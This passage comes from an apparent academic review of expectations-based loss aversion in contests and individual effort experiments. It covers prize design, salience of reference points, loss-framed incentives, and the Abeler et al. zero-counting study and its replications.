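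Strong loss aversion can lead even identical players to choose different efforts. When θ is above 2.5 in this example, the equilibrium with equal efforts becomes unstable, because a small increase by one player makes the other cut back by more. At θ = 3, there is an equilibrium in which one player puts in 25 units and the other none. Both dislike even odds so much that they accept very different efforts to avoid them. Gill and Stone suggest that this could explain why effort in fair laboratory tournaments varies more than theory predicts. They also note that experimenters tend to report average effort rather than the difference within each pair, so it is hard to tell such an equilibrium from ordinary confusion.

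The underdog can be the one who works hard. If the head start is only two percentage points and θ = 3, there is an equilibrium in which the underdog puts in 22 units of effort, the favourite does nothing, and the underdog wins 70 percent of the time. The favourite has no reason to respond, because moving back toward even odds would increase her disappointment. Bergerhoff and Vosen (2015), in *Can being behind get you ahead?*, likewise find that the trailing player may work harder and become the likely winner. But this example also has the opposite equilibrium, in which the favourite works and the underdog gives up, and the model alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

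Fallucchi and Trevisan apply the idea of a deserved reward to lottery contests and let players differ in how loss-averse they are. A player who becomes more loss-averse works harder if her chance of winning is above one half and less hard if it is below. For a loss-tolerant player, whose θ is negative, the effect is reversed. Two equally able players have equal chances of winning, even if one is very loss-averse and the other is loss-tolerant. They also write that the stronger of two loss-averse players works harder than she would without loss aversion, but they prove this by raising one player's θ while holding her rival's fixed. If both players become more loss-averse together, the lopsided example above is an exception to this claim.

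### Where the models disagree

With moderate loss aversion and choice-acclimating expectations, the gap in effort between strong and weak players widens in lottery contests, all-pay contests with hidden abilities, and rank-order tournaments. Predicted total effort falls in the lottery contest and in Mermer's single-prize example, but stays at 20 units in the tournament with a head start because the favourite's effort rises by the same amount as the underdog's falls.

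Even the result for two identical players depends on the type of contest. In an all-pay contest with known abilities, they compete until neither gains anything on average, so their average total spending equals the prize's value to them. Loss aversion lowers the value of an uncertain prize, so for a prize of 1, this spending falls from 1 to 0.9 at θ = 0.3, whereas in the lottery contest it stays at 0.5.

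All-pay contests also raise a technical problem, because evenly matched players have to choose their efforts at random. Dato, Grunewald and colleagues (2017), in *Expectation-based loss aversion and strategic interaction*, show that players with choice-acclimating expectations do not value a random choice between efforts at the average of what each effort is worth. Suppose one effort gives a player a 20 percent chance of a $100 prize and another gives her an 80 percent chance. At θ = 1, these are worth $4 and $64 before the cost of effort, an average of $34. If she flips a coin between them and her expectation adjusts to the coin flip, she has a 50 percent chance of winning, which is worth only $25. She would rather pick one effort, so the usual random equilibrium breaks down. To solve this problem, Ryvkin and Wu assume that the player first draws her effort and that her expectation then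 adjusts to the effort she drew. The 0.9 in the previous paragraph relies on this assumption. Mermer avoids the problem because each of her players chooses a definite effort, and only the rivals' hidden abilities make the outcome uncertain.

The effect of loss aversion also depends on when players form their expectations. If they form them before choosing effort, and the cost of effort is left out of the gain-loss comparison, loss aversion raises both players' stakes. In the close lottery contest with η = 1, total effort rises by about 7 percent as θ goes from 0 to 0.3. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues, who report that their results also hold in a preferred personal equilibrium, where players take their expectations as given.

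The conflict goes away if unplanned effort also feels like a loss, as it can in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. Suppose the two players plan the efforts in the table, 0.306 and 0.236. With η = 1 and λ = 1.3, the benefit of one more unit of effort is about 2.09 for the favourite and 2.22 for the underdog. The disutility of an unplanned unit is 2.3, and skipping a planned unit avoids only 2, so neither wants to change her plan. Each plan is also the player's best one given the other's effort, so both equilibrium concepts give the same result here. Whether loss aversion raises or lowers total effort can therefore depend on whether people feel unplanned effort as a loss. Dato, Grunewald and Müller compared the equilibrium concepts for two-player tournaments in 2018, but most models of contests with more players assume choice-acclimating expectations.

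### Dividing the prize money

If loss aversion discourages people who will probably lose, an organiser can respond by letting more of them win. When ten identical contestants compete for three equal prizes, each has a 30 percent chance of winning, and loss aversion multiplies the incentive to work by 1 − 0.4θ. With seven prizes, the chance is 70 percent and the multiplier is 1 + 0.4θ. In their 2024 paper on rank-order tournaments, Ryvkin and Wu prove that effort falls with loss aversion if at most half the contestants win prizes and rises if more than half share an equal top prize. They also find that, as long as everyone takes part, the best division of the prize money stays the same or becomes more equal as θ increases. If people can stay out, the organiser may do better with more unequal prizes and fewer contestants.

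Mermer reaches a similar conclusion for players with hidden abilities. Without loss aversion, a single prize in her three-player example produces more effort per player than two equal prizes, about 0.45 against 0.39. At θ = 0.8, two prizes produce slightly more, 0.344 against 0.335. The second prize encourages players of middling ability, but the most able work less because the first prize is smaller. The best number of prizes therefore depends on θ, the number of contestants and how much their abilities differ.

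In November 2026, Ryvkin and Wu studied an all-pay contest between identical players in which the organiser doesn't know how costly effort is for them. The organiser knows only that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and that costs are not too high overall. Ryvkin and Wu found that the organiser can guarantee the most effort by giving everyone the same prize except the person who comes last, who gets nothing. For five contestants and a budget of $1,000, this means four prizes of $250, as long as θ is at most 1.

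Above that level, the last-placed contestant should get a prize too. At θ = 2, the best division is four prizes of about $243 and a bottom prize of $27. The bottom prize makes entering less risky, but it also narrows the gap between finishing last and doing better, which motivates people once they have entered. Ryvkin and Wu find that it isn't worth making the bottom prize large enough for everyone to enter. At θ = 2, each of the five enters with about 93 percent probability, and at θ = 3 this falls to 90 percent, even though the bottom prize rises to about $59.

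More equal prizes offset only part of the effect of loss aversion in this contest. With five contestants, the effort that the organiser can guarantee is about 11 percent lower at θ = 1 than without loss aversion, and about 20 percent lower at θ = 2. In the 2024 tournament model, by contrast, loss aversion would raise effort when four of the five contestants share the top prize. To know whether loss aversion helps or hurts, an organiser therefore has to know how much luck the contest involves as well as how loss-averse the contestants are.

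## How the salience of a reference point could matter

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's expectation is her reference point whether or not anything draws her attention to it. Suppose two runners each have a 60 percent chance of reaching a final. One trains beside a board that shows the qualifying time in red, and the other has to work out her chances from old results. If both estimate their chances correctly, q is 0.6 for each, so they have the same stake in qualifying, V(1 + η + θq), however easily each noticed the cutoff. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly predict the risks they face, but describe this assumption as an imperfect first pass.

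For salience to matter, the model therefore needs an additional assumption. Attention might change a runner's expectation, so that she becomes too confident or too pessimistic when she keeps seeing the qualifying time. Or it might change which of several possible reference points she uses, without changing her expectation.

These two routes have different consequences near a cutoff. Suppose two contestants just on either side of it have actual chances of 52 and 48 percent of winning a $100 prize. With η = 1 and λ = 2, their stakes are $252 and $248 if they expect exactly those chances, a difference of less than 2 percent. If a conspicuous cutoff leads them to expect 70 and 30 percent instead, the stakes are $270 and $230, about 17 percent apart. Their efforts could then differ noticeably, but only because both misjudged their chances.

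The other way salience could matter requires several reference points to be available at once. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) review the literature in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and conclude that people may use more than one at the same time. But if attention only makes these two contestants put more weight on their expectations, little changes, because correct expectations of 52 and 48 percent are almost the same. A large gap appears if each contestant starts to use the side of the cutoff she is on as her reference point. A contestant who thinks of the prize as already hers has the same $300 stake as one who was certain of winning, and one who thinks of herself as out has the same $200 stake as one who was certain of losing. Such a reference point is closer to a status quo or a goal than to a rational expectation.

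### A contest with a salience switch

Krumer and colleagues include a salience parameter, s, in their all-pay contest between an optimist and a pessimist. Both players value winning at W, but the optimist recently performed just above a reference point and the pessimist just below it. The parameter s is 1 if the reference point is salient enough and 0 otherwise. The optimist's penalty for losing is d·s and the pessimist's bonus for winning is u·s, so their stakes are V₁ = W + d·s and V₂ = W + u·s.

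Suppose W = 1, d = 1 and u = 0.5. When s = 0, both stakes are 1, each player wins half the time, and each puts in 0.5 units of effort on average. When s = 1, the stakes are 2 and 1.5.

The efforts at s = 1 follow from the standard solution of an all-pay contest. Both players choose their effort at random, so every effort a player might choose has to be equally good for her. The pessimist never puts in more than her stake of 1.5, so the optimist never needs to either. The optimist has to spread her effort evenly between 0 and 1.5 to keep the pessimist indifferent, which gives the optimist an average effort of V₂/2, or 0.75. The pessimist has to put in nothing a quarter of the time and otherwise spread her effort evenly over the same range to keep the optimist indifferent, which gives the pessimist an average of V₂²/(2V₁), or 0.5625. The optimist wins whenever the pessimist puts in nothing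 and half the time otherwise, so she wins 62.5 percent of the time overall.

The effort formulas in the June 2025 draft give about 1.71 and 1.29 instead. These cannot be right, since the highest possible effort in the draft is 1.5. The formulas look like those for a lottery contest with the square missing from the denominator, so the error may be a copying mistake. They do give the correct ratio between the two efforts, and the draft's formulas for the chance of winning give the correct 62.5 percent, so the prediction about who works harder still holds. Krumer and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025 and write more cautiously in the new abstract that salience "may affect individuals' expectations" under reasonable assumptions.

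A less obvious problem for the "more to lose" argument is that, in the model, a higher stake does not raise the optimist's own average effort, V₂/2, which depends only on her rival's stake. If d rises from 0.5 to 1 while u stays at 0.5, the optimist still averages 0.75, but the pessimist's average falls from 0.75 to 0.5625. The optimist wins more often because her rival gives up more often. With d = 1 and u = 0, she wins 75 percent of the time while working no harder than she would without loss aversion.

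This requires two players who know each other's stakes, including how disappointed or delighted the other would be. Each ski jumper competes with 49 others for 30 places in the second round, so no single rival's stake could determine a jumper's effort in this way. The simpler calculation, which treats rivals' effort as fixed so that a larger stake leads directly to more effort, probably describes ski jumpers better.

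### What the switch turns off

The numbers in this example correspond to η = 0.5 and λ = 2 if each player was certain of the result beforehand. If they had expected their actual chances of 62.5 and 37.5 percent, the optimist would win only about 53 percent of the time. The model therefore makes more sense for contestants whose reference point is being in or out than for contestants with rational expectations.

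It is also unclear what reference point the players use when s = 0. In the model, gain-loss utility disappears. But a loss-averse person who overlooks one reference point presumably uses another, such as the status quo of having no prize or an expectation of even chances. The table shows what would happen in each case.

| What the players measure from | Stakes | Average efforts | Total effort | Optimist's chance |
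|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the model at s = 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Having no prize | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| An even chance of winning | 1.75 and 1.75 | 0.875 and 0.875 | 1.75 | 50% |
| A salient cutoff, s = 1 | 2 and 1.5 | 0.75 and 0.5625 | 1.31 | 62.5% |

The players are evenly matched in all three cases without a salient cutoff, and making the cutoff salient gives the optimist the same advantage in each. But total effort rises by 31 percent if the players previously compared outcomes with getting nothing, and falls by 25 percent if they previously expected even chances. A researcher cannot distinguish these cases by only comparing contestants just above a cutoff with those just below it. She would also need to know whether contestants near the cutoff, as a group, do better or worse when it becomes salient.

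### How attention might weight reference points

Krumer and colleagues take the idea that attention helps to form reference points from work by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. In the three economists' 2012 salience theory of choice, people have limited attention and give extra weight to payoffs that stand out. The theory ranks payoffs by salience, and each step down the ranking multiplies a payoff's weight by a number δ between 0 and 1. Salience has no effect if δ is 1, and as δ approaches 0, only the most salient payoff counts.

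*Framing, Expectations and Reference Points* (März, 2016) applies these weights to reference points. If a person thought two outcomes were equally likely and δ is 0.5, the more salient one gets two thirds of the weight in her later comparisons. März assumes that a reference point is more salient when the outcomes still possible lie on both sides of it. Under this assumption, a qualifying cutoff matters most to contestants who could still finish on either side of it.

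März's model also allows attention to distort the expectation itself. Whatever a person notices first gets some probability, even if it can't happen, and the probabilities of the possible outcomes shrink accordingly. Suppose someone will receive either €7.50 or €12.50 with equal probability, but notices €15 first and gives it a probability of 20 percent. The other two amounts then get 40 percent each, and her expected payment rises from €10 to €11.

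To test this, März e-mailed 96 participants the day before an experiment at the Université libre de Bruxelles. Each had an even chance of receiving €7.50 or €12.50, which März described in one of three ways. The control group read these two amounts. A gain group read that they would receive €5 and then either €2.50 or €7.50 more. A loss group read that they would receive €15 and then lose either €2.50 or €7.50. Nobody could take home €5 or €15, so neither amount should have affected a rational expectation.

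In the laboratory, participants first stated how much they expected to earn. The gain group's answers averaged less than €10 and differed significantly from the control group's. The loss group's average was above €10, but the difference from the control group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The participants then learned how much they had earned and made 20 choices between keeping the money and betting it. Those with €7.50, for example, could bet it in lotteries that paid €2.50 or €10, with the odds improving with each question.

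The three groups took about the same amount of risk. A difference appeared only after März controlled for characteristics such as gender and education, and only among the 50 people who had received the lower amount. In this subgroup, the gain group chose about 2.2 fewer risky options than the control group (p = 0.08), and the loss group about 2.5 fewer (p = 0.046). März suggests that disappointment brought the irrelevant €5 or €15 back to mind. But with a reference point of €15, every lottery outcome is a loss, which should, if anything, encourage risk-taking. März's model can explain the opposite result only if people put a small weight on the €15 and salience then reduces that weight further.

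The stated expectations are the stronger evidence here, since they show that wording can change what people say they expect when the odds are clear. The risk results depend on a small subgroup and on the choice of controls, and the experiment did not measure effort.

### Nominal values

A cutoff can also be hard to recognise when the rank people see differs from the rank that counts. Before the 2017–18 season, ten top ski jumpers did not have to qualify, so the athlete who came 20th in qualifying entered the main event as number 30. The athletes knew both ranks. Krumer and colleagues argue that the athletes still thought in terms of the nominal rank, the one on the results list, which made the cutoff at 30 less salient.

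The argument relies on research into money illusion, the tendency to think about money without adjusting for inflation. *Money illusion* (Shafir, Diamond and Tversky, 1997) proposed that people think of a transaction in both nominal and real terms, and that mixing the two biases them toward the nominal value. One of its survey questions compares two graduates with the same starting salary. One gets a 2 percent raise in a year without inflation, and the other gets a 5 percent raise when inflation is 4 percent.

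Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, repeated the survey in Beijing and also report the American answers. Among the Americans, 71 percent correctly said that the graduate with the 2 percent raise was doing better in economic terms, but 64 percent of those asked about happiness thought that the other graduate would be happier. In Beijing, the shares were 82 and 61 percent. People can thus calculate a real value correctly and still expect feelings to follow the nominal one, as the ski jumping argument assumes.

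Another question, about three people who each sold a house after a year, gives less support. In the American sample, 48 percent ranked first the seller who had made a nominal gain of 23 percent but a real loss of 2 percent. In Beijing, only 12 percent did, and 64 percent correctly chose a seller who had made a nominal loss but a real gain. Mees and Franses surveyed economics students at two leading universities and employees of the technology company Alibaba, who may have had more practice with such calculations, just as professional ski jumpers have plenty of practice with qualifying ranks. All these answers also concern imaginary people, and the respondents had no money at stake.

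There is some evidence from real wages that round numbers matter. Englmaier, Peterhammer and Stowasser (*Paying and Incentivizing Agents with Reference-dependent Preferences*) used surveys and social-security records to compare employees whose gross monthly pay was just below a multiple of €1,000 with those just above it. They found marked differences in satisfaction, loyalty and effort, although the difference in pay was small.

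Nominal thinking could, however, affect ski jumpers differently. *Nominal illusion and loss aversion* (Krumer, 2024), a seminar abstract for an earlier version of the ski jumping study, described athletes who see themselves as farther from the reference point than they are. An athlete who came 20th in qualifying might feel about ten places clear of the cutoff, and so would one who came 21st. If athletes measured this way, the gap in performance would move to those who came 30th and 31st in qualifying and entered the main event as numbers 40 and 41. If the cutoff had merely lost its salience, there would be no gap in either place.

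### Pay that workers can lose

Researchers have studied framing most often with bonuses. An employer can promise a bonus to workers who meet a target, or pay it in advance and take it back from those who miss the target. A given performance earns the same pay under both contracts, so a worker who predicts her chances correctly has the same expectation under both. *Do People Anticipate Loss Aversion?* (Imas, Sadoff and Samek, 2015) points out that expectations-based loss aversion then predicts no difference in effort. If workers instead compare outcomes with what they currently have, loss aversion predicts more effort when the bonus is paid in advance. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a $100 bonus is worth $200 to a worker who has yet to earn it and $300 to one who could lose it.

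Hossain and List found in 2012 that factory workers produced more when they could lose a bonus than when they could earn one. Imas and colleagues tested the same idea with 83 participants at Carnegie Mellon University, who had 90 seconds to move as many on-screen sliders as possible to a marked point. The prize for reaching an undisclosed target was a custom-made T-shirt. Participants who had to earn the shirt completed 15.35 sliders on average. Those who had it on their desk from the start, and had to return it if they missed the target, completed 17.27, about 12.5 percent more.

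The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but this p-value is probably too low, because Imas and colleagues assigned whole sessions of four to eight people to one contract or the other, then compared the participants as if they had assigned each one separately. Their evidence that loss aversion caused the difference is also weak. More loss-averse participants did somewhat better under the loss contract (p = 0.06), but this relationship did not differ significantly between the two contracts (p = 0.13).

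In a second experiment, people gave up an average of $2.54 for the chance to work under the loss contract, compared with $1.76 for the gain contract. Loss aversion around the status quo predicts the opposite, because people would avoid contracts that expose them to losses. Imas and colleagues suggest that some people choose a loss contract to make themselves work harder later.

The wording of a contract may also change what people expect. Brooks, Stremitzer and Tontrup (2012), in *Framing Contracts*, found that participants took a loss frame as a sign that earning the bonus was the normal result. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. With a $100 bonus, η = 1 and λ = 2, a worker who expected a 20 percent chance of the bonus values an increase from 20 to 80 percent at $132. If she had expected an 80 percent chance, she would value the same increase at $168. If the extra effort costs her an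 amount between these two, she will work hard only if she expected to. The two contracts can then lead to different effort even though expectations are correct under both. But if she always follows the plan with the higher expected utility, as in a preferred personal equilibrium, the wording again makes no difference.

A prominent number might affect effort even if it is nobody's expectation. Abeler and colleagues included a control for this possibility in their laboratory experiment on effort.

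Frames may also matter when the reward is a grade. *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (Ertl, Holb and Bakó, 2026) compares three ways of scoring a macroeconomics course at Corvinus University of Budapest. A gain group started at zero and earned points, a loss group started with 100 points and lost them for mistakes, and a hybrid group earned points during the semester but could only lose them in the final exam. The thesis version, in *Essays in Behavioral Economics* (Ertl, 2025), covers 321 students. Scoring by losses raised results by 2.5 to 5 percentage points during the semester and 7 to 9 in the final exam.

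The hybrid group is especially useful because its scoring changed. During the semester, its students scored about 11 percentage points lower than the loss group. In the final exam, when both groups could only lose points, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the frame itself had an effect, and that the effect did not wear off among students who had been scored that way all semester.

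But the groups were not fully comparable. About 61 percent of the loss group had their practical class on a Tuesday, compared with none of the gain group, and more of the gain group had paid work. The researchers controlled for both. Teachers also knew which frame they were using when they marked the semester tests, but this matters less for the final exam, which was multiple choice.

Teachers may also respond to loss framing. Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion*, paid teachers in advance and asked for the money back if their students did not improve enough. Mathematics scores rose by 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations, while an ordinary bonus had smaller, statistically insignificant effects.

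Other experiments have found that loss framing has no benefit, or even does harm. In *Bonus versus Penalty*, de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues (2016) found no significant difference in effort between bonus and penalty contracts, whether or not participants knew while working if they had met the target. *The negative consequences of loss framed performance incentives* describes an experiment at 294 car dealerships, some of which received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. The estimates are imprecise but suggest a substantial negative effect, partly because prepayment gave dealers more reason to game the system. Ertl cites an education study in which loss scoring had no overall effect and women did worse under it. Overall, loss frames have worked much better in laboratories than in workplaces, and the average laboratory effect is close to zero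 after correction for publication bias.

A qualifying rank is also a weaker frame than a prepaid bonus or a T-shirt on the desk. An athlete who ranks 30th receives nothing that she would have to give back, so the rank can affect her effort only if she begins to think of a place in the next round as hers. Professional athletes have strong reasons to try hard on either side of the cutoff, which limits how much a frame can change their effort.

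## Laboratory experiments on individual effort

In a contest, anything that changes a player's expectation of winning can also change how her rival behaves. Some experimenters have therefore had each participant work alone for pay that depends partly on chance. *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known of these experiments, in which people worked longer when they had reason to expect more money. Later experiments have given weaker and sometimes contradictory results.

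### Counting zeros

Participants in an experiment by Abeler and colleagues counted the zeros in tables of 150 randomly ordered zeros and ones. The researchers chose this task because it is boring and useless, so nobody would do it for pleasure or as a favour to them. Each participant practised for four minutes. In the main part, she accumulated 20 cents for each correct table and could stop whenever she liked within an hour. Before the main part, she chose one of two closed envelopes, each containing a card that determined her pay. With one card she would receive her accumulated earnings, and with the other a fixed payment. She opened her envelope only after she stopped working.

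The fixed payment was €3 for 60 University of Bonn students and €7 for another 60. They arrived at least 20 minutes apart and worked alone behind a closed door, so they could not copy one another.

If a participant cares only about money and effort, the size of the fixed payment should not affect how hard she works. Completing one more table raises her expected pay by 10 cents regardless of the fixed payment, because she has an even chance of receiving her earnings. The fixed payment should also have no effect if her reference point is the status quo.

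With a choice-acclimating expectation, the fixed payment does matter. Suppose she stops with earnings of x and the fixed payment is f. She then expects x or f with equal probability, and her utility is

U = (x + f)/2 − θ|x − f|/4 − cost of effort.

The middle term is the deduction θP(1 − P) from the contest formula, with P fixed at one half and the gap between the two payments in place of the prize. Effort changes the size of this gap, whereas in a contest it changes the probability of winning. While her earnings are below f, one more table narrows the gap by 20 cents, which reduces the deduction by 5θ cents. Once her earnings are above f, one more table widens the gap and increases the deduction by the same amount.

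With θ = 1, another table is therefore worth 15 cents when earnings are below the fixed payment and only 5 cents when they are above it. Someone who needs 8 cents to make counting another table worthwhile will stop when her earnings reach the fixed payment. A higher fixed payment keeps the incentive at 15 cents for longer, so average effort should rise. Unusually many people should also stop when they have earned exactly €3 or €7.

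Participants stopped working after accumulating €7.37 on average when the fixed payment was €3 and €9.22 when it was €7, a 25 percent increase (p = 0.046). With the higher payment, they also worked about six minutes longer, up from an average of 32 minutes. The most common stopping point in each treatment was the fixed payment. With the €3 payment, 15 percent stopped at exactly €3 and 3.3 percent at exactly €7. With the €7 payment, 1.7 percent stopped at €3 and 16.7 percent at €7.

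The clustering is striking, but it comes from only nine people in one treatment and ten in the other. Most participants with the €3 payment kept working well after their earnings passed that amount, which is hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of loss aversion. At θ = 2, participants gain nothing from completing another table once their earnings exceed the fixed payment, so nobody should continue. Either θ was lower for most of these students, or their expectations did not fully adjust to their choices.

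Abeler and colleagues also measured loss aversion directly. After the task, participants could accept or reject six coin flips with a possible gain of €6 and possible losses ranging from €2 to €7. Participants had stopped about €0.49 closer to the fixed payment for each additional flip they rejected. This supports the theory, because neither ordinary risk aversion nor a status quo reference point predicts it. But the number of flips rejected explains only about 2 percent of the variation in how close people stopped.

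### Separating the number from the expectation

People might also stop at €3 just because they keep seeing the number. Abeler and colleagues tested this with two more treatments, each with 60 new participants.

In the first, called SAL, each card entitled the participant to either her accumulated earnings or those earnings plus €3. The instructions and screens mentioned €3 as often as before, but it was now a bonus she would get or miss regardless of how much she worked. The two outcomes always differed by €3, so she could not reduce the gap by stopping at a particular point. The piece rate was 10 cents, which kept the expected pay for another table the same.

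The second treatment, NOSAL, instead used cards that listed either €5 plus the accumulated earnings or €8. The number 3 did not appear anywhere, but a participant could still make the two outcomes equal by earning €3.

| Treatment | The two possible payments | Stopped at exactly €3 | Average number of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed payment | Earnings, or €3 | 15.0% | 37 |
| High fixed payment | Earnings, or €7 | 1.7% | about 46 |
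| SAL | Earnings, or earnings plus €3 | 3.3% | 49 |
| NOSAL | €5 plus earnings, or €8 | 13.3% | 31 |

In SAL, only two people stopped at €3, significantly fewer than with the ordinary €3 payment (p = 0.027). Reaching €3 took 30 tables instead of 15, but 65 percent of SAL participants counted at least 30. Participants in SAL also worked harder on average. Loss aversion predicts this, because it gave them no reason to hold back after passing €3. Ordinary risk aversion predicts it too, since a certain 10 cents is better than an even chance of 20, so the clustering at €3 is better evidence of loss aversion than the difference in average effort.

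These results rule out the idea that a prominent number alone makes people stop there. In a last control treatment, an extra €4 up front did not make people work harder, which rules out gratitude for higher pay as an explanation.

The control treatments do not show whether an expectation has to be salient before it affects effort. All participants could see both possible payments on the screen while they worked, so their expectations were always easy to notice. NOSAL comes closest to a test, because participants had to subtract 5 from 8 to find the amount that would make the payments equal. Eight of them stopped at that amount, compared with nine when it was printed on the card. This suggests that people can respond to a reference point they have to work out. But they had plenty of time to do so, and with 60 people per treatment, a moderate drop in the number stopping there would have been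 hard to detect.

Participants may also have taken the fixed payment as a hint about how much to earn. *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (Heffetz, 2018) develops this objection, which Ericson and Fuster had raised earlier. No participant knew that others had a different fixed payment, so someone who saw €7 might have concluded that people ought to earn about €7. Neither SAL nor NOSAL rules this out. In SAL, the €3 bonus came on top of earnings, so it gave no hint about how much to earn. In NOSAL, a participant could still infer that €3 of work was normal.

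A hint could also explain why the higher fixed payment seemed to increase the share of participants who earned more than €7. About 42 percent of those with the €3 payment did so, compared with 55 percent of those with the €7 payment. The loss-aversion model predicts equal shares, because above €7 another table is worth equally little in both treatments. But the difference is only eight people and could be due to chance.

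### The direct replication

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, including this one. For each, they chose one main finding, published their plan in advance and recruited enough people to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 findings replicated, and the average effect was 66 percent of the original.

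The finding that a higher fixed payment raises effort was not among the eleven. Heffetz reports that the replication had 318 participants and found an effect 36 percent as large as the original, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.160). If earnings varied about as much as in Bonn, this corresponds to roughly €0.67 instead of €1.85. The original estimate is within the replication's confidence interval, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together, they suggest a real but smaller effect, and the original p-value of 0.046 was not strong evidence for a large one. The replication tested average effort, so it does not establish whether the clustering at the fixed payment is real.

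### Changing the odds

In *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017) used the same task in the United States with nine treatments. Four offered a single fixed payment of $0, $3, $7 or $14. As in Bonn, people worked less when the fixed payment was $3 than when it was $7. But they worked about as hard for $0 and $14 as for $7. The $0 result is especially hard to reconcile with the theory, because all earnings are above a fixed payment of $0, so loss aversion should reduce effort from the first table on.

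Three other treatments removed the hint. Participants had an even chance of receiving their earnings, and otherwise received either $14 or $0. Everyone saw the same two amounts, and only the odds differed. Let p be the chance of receiving $14 and q the chance of receiving $0. For earnings between the two amounts, another 20-cent table is worth

10[1 + θ(p − q)] cents.

A higher p makes a participant more likely to compare her earnings with the $14 she might have received, and earning more would make that comparison less painful. With θ = 1, the table is worth 7.5 cents if p is one eighth, 10 cents if p is two eighths and 12.5 cents if p is three eighths, so effort should rise steadily with p.

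Instead, average earnings were $7.35 in the first case, $4.86 in the second and $8.34 in the third. Both the fall (p = 0.04) and the rise (p = 0.006) are statistically significant. Standard theory predicts that the odds make no difference, so it cannot explain this pattern either. Heffetz knows of no model that would predict it. With only about 30 people per treatment, the low average in the second case may partly reflect an unusually unmotivated group.

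Heffetz suspected that participants understood the odds but had not got used to them. He thought a belief may have to "sink in" before it becomes a reference point. To speed this up, he had people roll a die many times before they worked, so that they experienced a one-in-six chance instead of just reading about it. For comparison, he showed some participants an even chance, which did not match the odds they faced. He used the $0 and $14 payments with more extreme odds, with p set to either one twelfth or five twelfths.

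| Experiment | Average earnings, low chance of $14 | Average earnings, high chance of $14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and colleagues, one eighth and three eighths | $7.35 | $8.34 | $0.99 |
| Heffetz, demonstration of an even chance | $5.81 | $6.65 | $0.84 |
| Heffetz, demonstration of a one-in-six chance | $6.42 | $5.86 | −$0.56 |
| Heffetz, one-in-six demonstration on screen, with both the coin flips and the die rolls that decided pay | $5.14 | $6.36 | $1.22 |

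None of these differences is statistically significant. Their precision-weighted average is about $0.80 in the predicted direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$0.30 to $1.90. The four comparisons are therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one in Bonn.

The demonstration did make a difference when people chose between two objects. Heffetz gave each participant one object by coin flip and told her how likely she was to keep it whatever she chose. Without a matching demonstration, a stronger expectation of keeping the object did not increase the endowment effect, which was 7 percentage points with a strong expectation and 21 with a weak one. After participants had rolled the die, the effect was 20 points with a strong expectation and 2 with a weak one, as the theory predicts. Experiencing the odds may therefore matter for some reference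 points, but the experiments on effort did not find that it matters there.

### Opposite responses

Some people are loss-tolerant, and the theory predicts that they will respond to expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people. In *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier experiments had missed the effect because they averaged over both types. The latest version, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, January 2026), adds an effort experiment with 500 participants at the University of California, San Diego.

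The participants transcribed rows of blurry Greek text. They first said how many rows they would transcribe at each of 30 piece rates, some certain and some uncertain. If a rate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 cents, someone with λ = 2 and η = 1 should work as if it were a certain 15 cents, and someone with λ = 0.5 and the same η as if it were 22.5 cents. Campos-Mercade and colleagues compared each participant's choices at certain and uncertain rates to estimate λ, which averaged 1.65. About 71 percent of the participants were loss-averse and 29 percent loss-tolerant, although for half of them the estimate was too imprecise to rule out λ = 1.

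Each participant then made two more choices, in which she had an even chance of receiving 20 cents per row and otherwise received $20 or $0. The chance of receiving $20 was 5 percent in the low condition and 45 percent in the high condition. With λ = 2, another row is worth 6 cents in the low condition and 14 cents in the high one. With λ = 0.5, it is worth 12 cents in the low condition but only 8 cents in the high one, so a loss-tolerant person should complete fewer rows when she expects more money.

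On average, people chose to do about 26 percent more work in the high condition. The increase was about 10 percentage points larger for each additional unit of loss aversion (λ). This is the most direct evidence so far that loss aversion is involved in how effort responds to expectations. Campos-Mercade and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and everyone saw the same possible payments, so a hint from a single fixed amount cannot explain the result. But most of the analysis compares two choices by the same person, who could see what had changed between them. Comparisons between different people give noisier results in the same direction.

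The predicted reversal did not appear. Loss-tolerant people also worked slightly more on average in the high condition, and people overall reacted less to the odds than their estimated λ implied. Measurement error could explain some of this, since many people classed as loss-tolerant may not be. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also consider other possible reasons, including attention, salience and slow adjustment of the reference point. A separate measure of loss aversion, based on money lotteries, did not predict who would respond to the odds, although a similar measure in Bonn predicted how close to the fixed payment people stopped.

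Opposite responses from loss-averse and loss-tolerant participants also cannot fully explain the earlier effort results. In San Diego, a 1 percent higher piece rate raised effort by about 0.5 percent. With that elasticity, a person with λ = 2 should do about 55 percent more work in the high condition, and a person with λ = 0.5 about 19 percent less. If three quarters of people have λ = 2 and the rest have λ = 0.5, average effort still rises by about 37 percent. Loss-tolerant participants would make the effect harder to detect in a small experiment, but they would not cancel it out.

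They also would not produce the dip that Gneezy and colleagues found. When $14 and $0 are equally likely, p − q is zero and another table is worth 10 cents to everyone, regardless of θ. For average effort to be lowest at that point, people would have to respond more than proportionally to pay. The San Diego estimates suggest they respond about half as much as that.

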